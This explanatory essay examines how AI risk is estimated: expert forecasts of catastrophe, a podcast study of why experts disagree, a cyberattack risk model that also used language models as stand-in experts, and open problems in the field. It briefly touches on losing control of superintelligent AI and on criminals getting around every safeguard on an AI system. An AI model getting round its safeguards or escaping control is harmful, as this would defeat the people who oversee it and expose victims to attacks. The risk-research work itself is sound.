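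Experts could also interpret the wording differently. The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year. An expert thinking about money might expect a few bad years of online crime to pass the new threshold, while one thinking about deaths would have to imagine a million people dying. The two could give very different probabilities even if they agreed about what AI will do.

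"Pragmatic" precautions could also mean anything from better testing to strict regulation. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that naming a specific budget would influence the answers, and they accept that the experts probably imagined different policies.

Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the best known, held in 2022, counted only events that killed about 800 million people. That definition must explain part of the gap, and the mix of respondents probably explains some of it too, since the AI experts in that tournament were much more worried about extinction than the forecasters were.

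A panel could reduce these problems by asking about deaths and financial losses separately, and by inviting a random sample from a published list of experts. It could then follow up with those who did not reply and check whether their answers differed from those of the people who replied at first.

### Why AI experts disagree

Clearer questions would not remove all the disagreement, as the Delphi experts' written comments on AI systems that act against human goals show. One expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on its own, enough to sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. Another denied that AI has goals at all and thought any harm would come from human values built into it. People can check the first forecast in 2030, but the second claim is partly about what the word "goal" means.

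In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure which kinds of dispute matter most. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's arguments about AI and sorted the claims in them into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. The researchers then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one that a different speaker made on the same topic. In each pair that conflicted, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

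| Share of root disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values and definitions | 15% | 7% | 40% |

In the arguments about existential risk, 39% of the claims were about current facts, but only 19% of the root disagreements were. Both sides mostly accept the same facts about today's systems and draw different conclusions from them.

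For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control for ever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. A panel could track whether AI is improving gradually, but it could not safely test whether people would recover from a catastrophic failure.

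The debate about relationships is different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that talking to AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he thinks human company is better in itself. If a panel asked both of them for the probability that AI companions will harm people, they might give different figures because they disagree about what counts as harm. (This debate had the fewest arguments, so its larger share of disputes over values and definitions could be due to chance.)

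Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. One host chose them, and a guest who made many arguments appears in many pairs. Language models did the sorting, and a forecast can be hard to tell apart from a claim about causes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than identifying the root of a dispute.

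The main result agrees with an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues describe, in which small groups of experts with opposing views worked together for months. Those experts also differed mainly over causes and forecasts. They worked out what they disagreed about, but finished almost as far apart as they had started.

One reason may be that the disputed claims rest on broader background views. In the jobs debate, optimists think AI will create new work as earlier technologies did, while pessimists think the pattern will break because AI can do mental work. On existential risk, optimists tend to see AI as a product that engineers design, while pessimists tend to see it as something whose abilities its makers can't foresee. One year's evidence will rarely overturn such general views. Like the experts who began with different estimates of the poultry virus, the two sides can learn the same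 new fact and still disagree widely.

### Splitting one risk into steps

Experts have less room for such disputes when the question is narrower. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from fraudulent emails to the sabotage of large infrastructure. One model covers criminals who break into a small company's computers, steal and lock its files, and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated the damage in five stages.

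1. They divided the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious software, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
2. They estimated each part of the risk without AI, from police reports, security companies' data and past cases.
3. They chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of AI's hacking skills. One test consists of puzzles from hacking competitions and the other of real software flaws.
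4. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each part of the risk would change if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a given task. The experts followed the IDEA protocol.
5. They ran a simulation. The computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each part of the risk from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times.

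The multiplication in the last stage was:

annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers took every value in a run from the same expert, which kept each expert's view of the risk intact. The final distribution therefore includes both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also moved further apart as the AI system they were asked about became more capable, while their probabilities did not. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

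Two invented experts show what this does to the total.

| | First expert | Second expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $500,000 | 2.5 |
| Annual damage | $20 million | $480 million | 24 |

The experts' estimates never differ by more than a factor of 3 on any one line, but their totals differ by a factor of 24. Most of that gap comes from how many criminals they think there are and how much they think each attack costs, but a minister who saw only the totals might attribute it to disagreement about how much AI helps hackers.

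Small differences in probability can also build up. If an attack has ten steps, an expert who gives each one an 80% chance of success puts the whole attack at 11%, while one who says 90% puts it at 35%.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. They calculated a correlation for each expert, which would be 1 if the ranges always widened with distance from the group. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were confident even when nobody else agreed with them. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI system was. The simulation drew on all nine experts equally, so each mistake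 affected about a ninth of its runs.

### When language models stand in for experts

The ransomware risk model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 people to find nine who would do it. For the other eight risk models, they asked a language model to answer as each of five invented personas.

They tested this substitute on the ransomware model, for which they had human answers. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was sometimes more than ten times the substitute's.

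In two of the nine risk models, the language model's answers implied that the AI of autumn 2025 had reduced the expected damage. One was for spying by states and the other for ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model argued that clumsy AI tools could get in skilled hackers' way. But the researchers also found a less interesting cause, which was that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. For quantities, they used a type of distribution whose average is:

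average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely damage is $10 million and the range runs from $1 million to $100 million, the average is $23.5 million. If the range narrows to between $5 million and $15 million, the average falls to $10 million, although the most likely damage has not changed. A panel whose estimate falls should check whether the experts became less worried or only gave narrower ranges.

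Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could point out any they thought were wrong.

### What the modellers cannot yet do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, lists the weaknesses of such models. The field is small, and Malcolm Murray is an author of this paper, the cyberattack study and the Delphi study, so the three are not independent.

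Modellers often assume that the parts of a risk vary independently, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose two parts of a risk could each multiply the damage by 1 or by 10, with equal probability. If they are independent, they multiply it by about 30 on average, with a 25% chance of multiplying it by 100. If they always have the same value, the average is about 51 and the chance of multiplying it by 100 is 50%. Estimating how the parts are related takes a lot of work, because a model with five parts has 10 pairs and one with ten parts has 45.

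Risk models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods might give lower limits on the total risk. That holds only if the models' estimates are not too high for the risks they cover. Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals could get around every safeguard on an AI system and that defenders would not respond with better protection. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage, so their figures could be too high for the attacks they include and still leave out many others.

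The hardest problem is checking the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Even for cyberattacks, records are incomplete because victims often keep quiet and criminals rarely describe their failures. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to estimate how much damage they would have done without it. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare how well they do with and without AI. Such experiments are expensive and can test only existing systems.

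Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both might rank the same precaution as the most effective at reducing it. A minister with a fixed budget could use that ranking without knowing which estimate was right, but she would need an estimate she could trust to decide how large the budget should be.

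### Which estimates can support a range

An uncertainty range is easiest to defend when the outcome will soon be known, everyone counts the same thing, and past forecasts show how often such ranges have contained the actual outcome. Some AI estimates meet these conditions much better than others.

| Quantity | What a panel could publish now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a fixed test next year | A range with a stated probability | The result will show whether the range was right |
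| The chance that one step of a familiar cyberattack succeeds with a given AI system | A range, labelled as expert judgement | Experts differ less here, and experiments could test it |
| The number of attackers, or the damage per attack | An order of magnitude | Criminals and victims hide the data |
| Total damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks | A partial total with its assumptions | Risk models leave out many kinds of attack |
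| The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | The distribution of experts' answers | It depends heavily on who answers and how they read the question |
| The probability of losing control of AI | The distribution of experts' answers, with the causes they dispute | Nobody can check the estimates against past cases |

Even the first row should be read with caution, because experts seem to have underestimated AI's recent progress on the FrontierMath test. One bad forecast doesn't prove a general bias, but a panel that forecasts test scores should still set the top of its range higher than its members are inclined to.

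Experts who underestimate how fast AI will improve may still judge its danger correctly. Someone can be wrong about how soon AI will solve a mathematics problem and still be right that solving it will not help anyone build a weapon. A panel can separate the two questions by asking experts to estimate the risk at a given level of ability, as Murray and colleagues did. The best score on their hacking puzzles rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in autumn 2025. Their experts had not tied their estimates to a date, so if AI improved faster than expected, readers would only need to use the estimate for a more capable system.

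Suppose two experts agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 30% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. One thinks fast progress is 20% likely, so her overall estimate is 10%. The other thinks it is 80% likely, so his is 25%. If a panel publishes "10% to 25%" and progress turns out to be fast, both experts will move to 30%, which is outside the published range. If the panel had published the 30% and the 5% separately, it would not need to change either figure.

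This works only if experts agree about what AI would do at each level of ability, and they don't agree about loss of control. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on how capable AI will be in 2030 and still disagree about whether anyone could control it.
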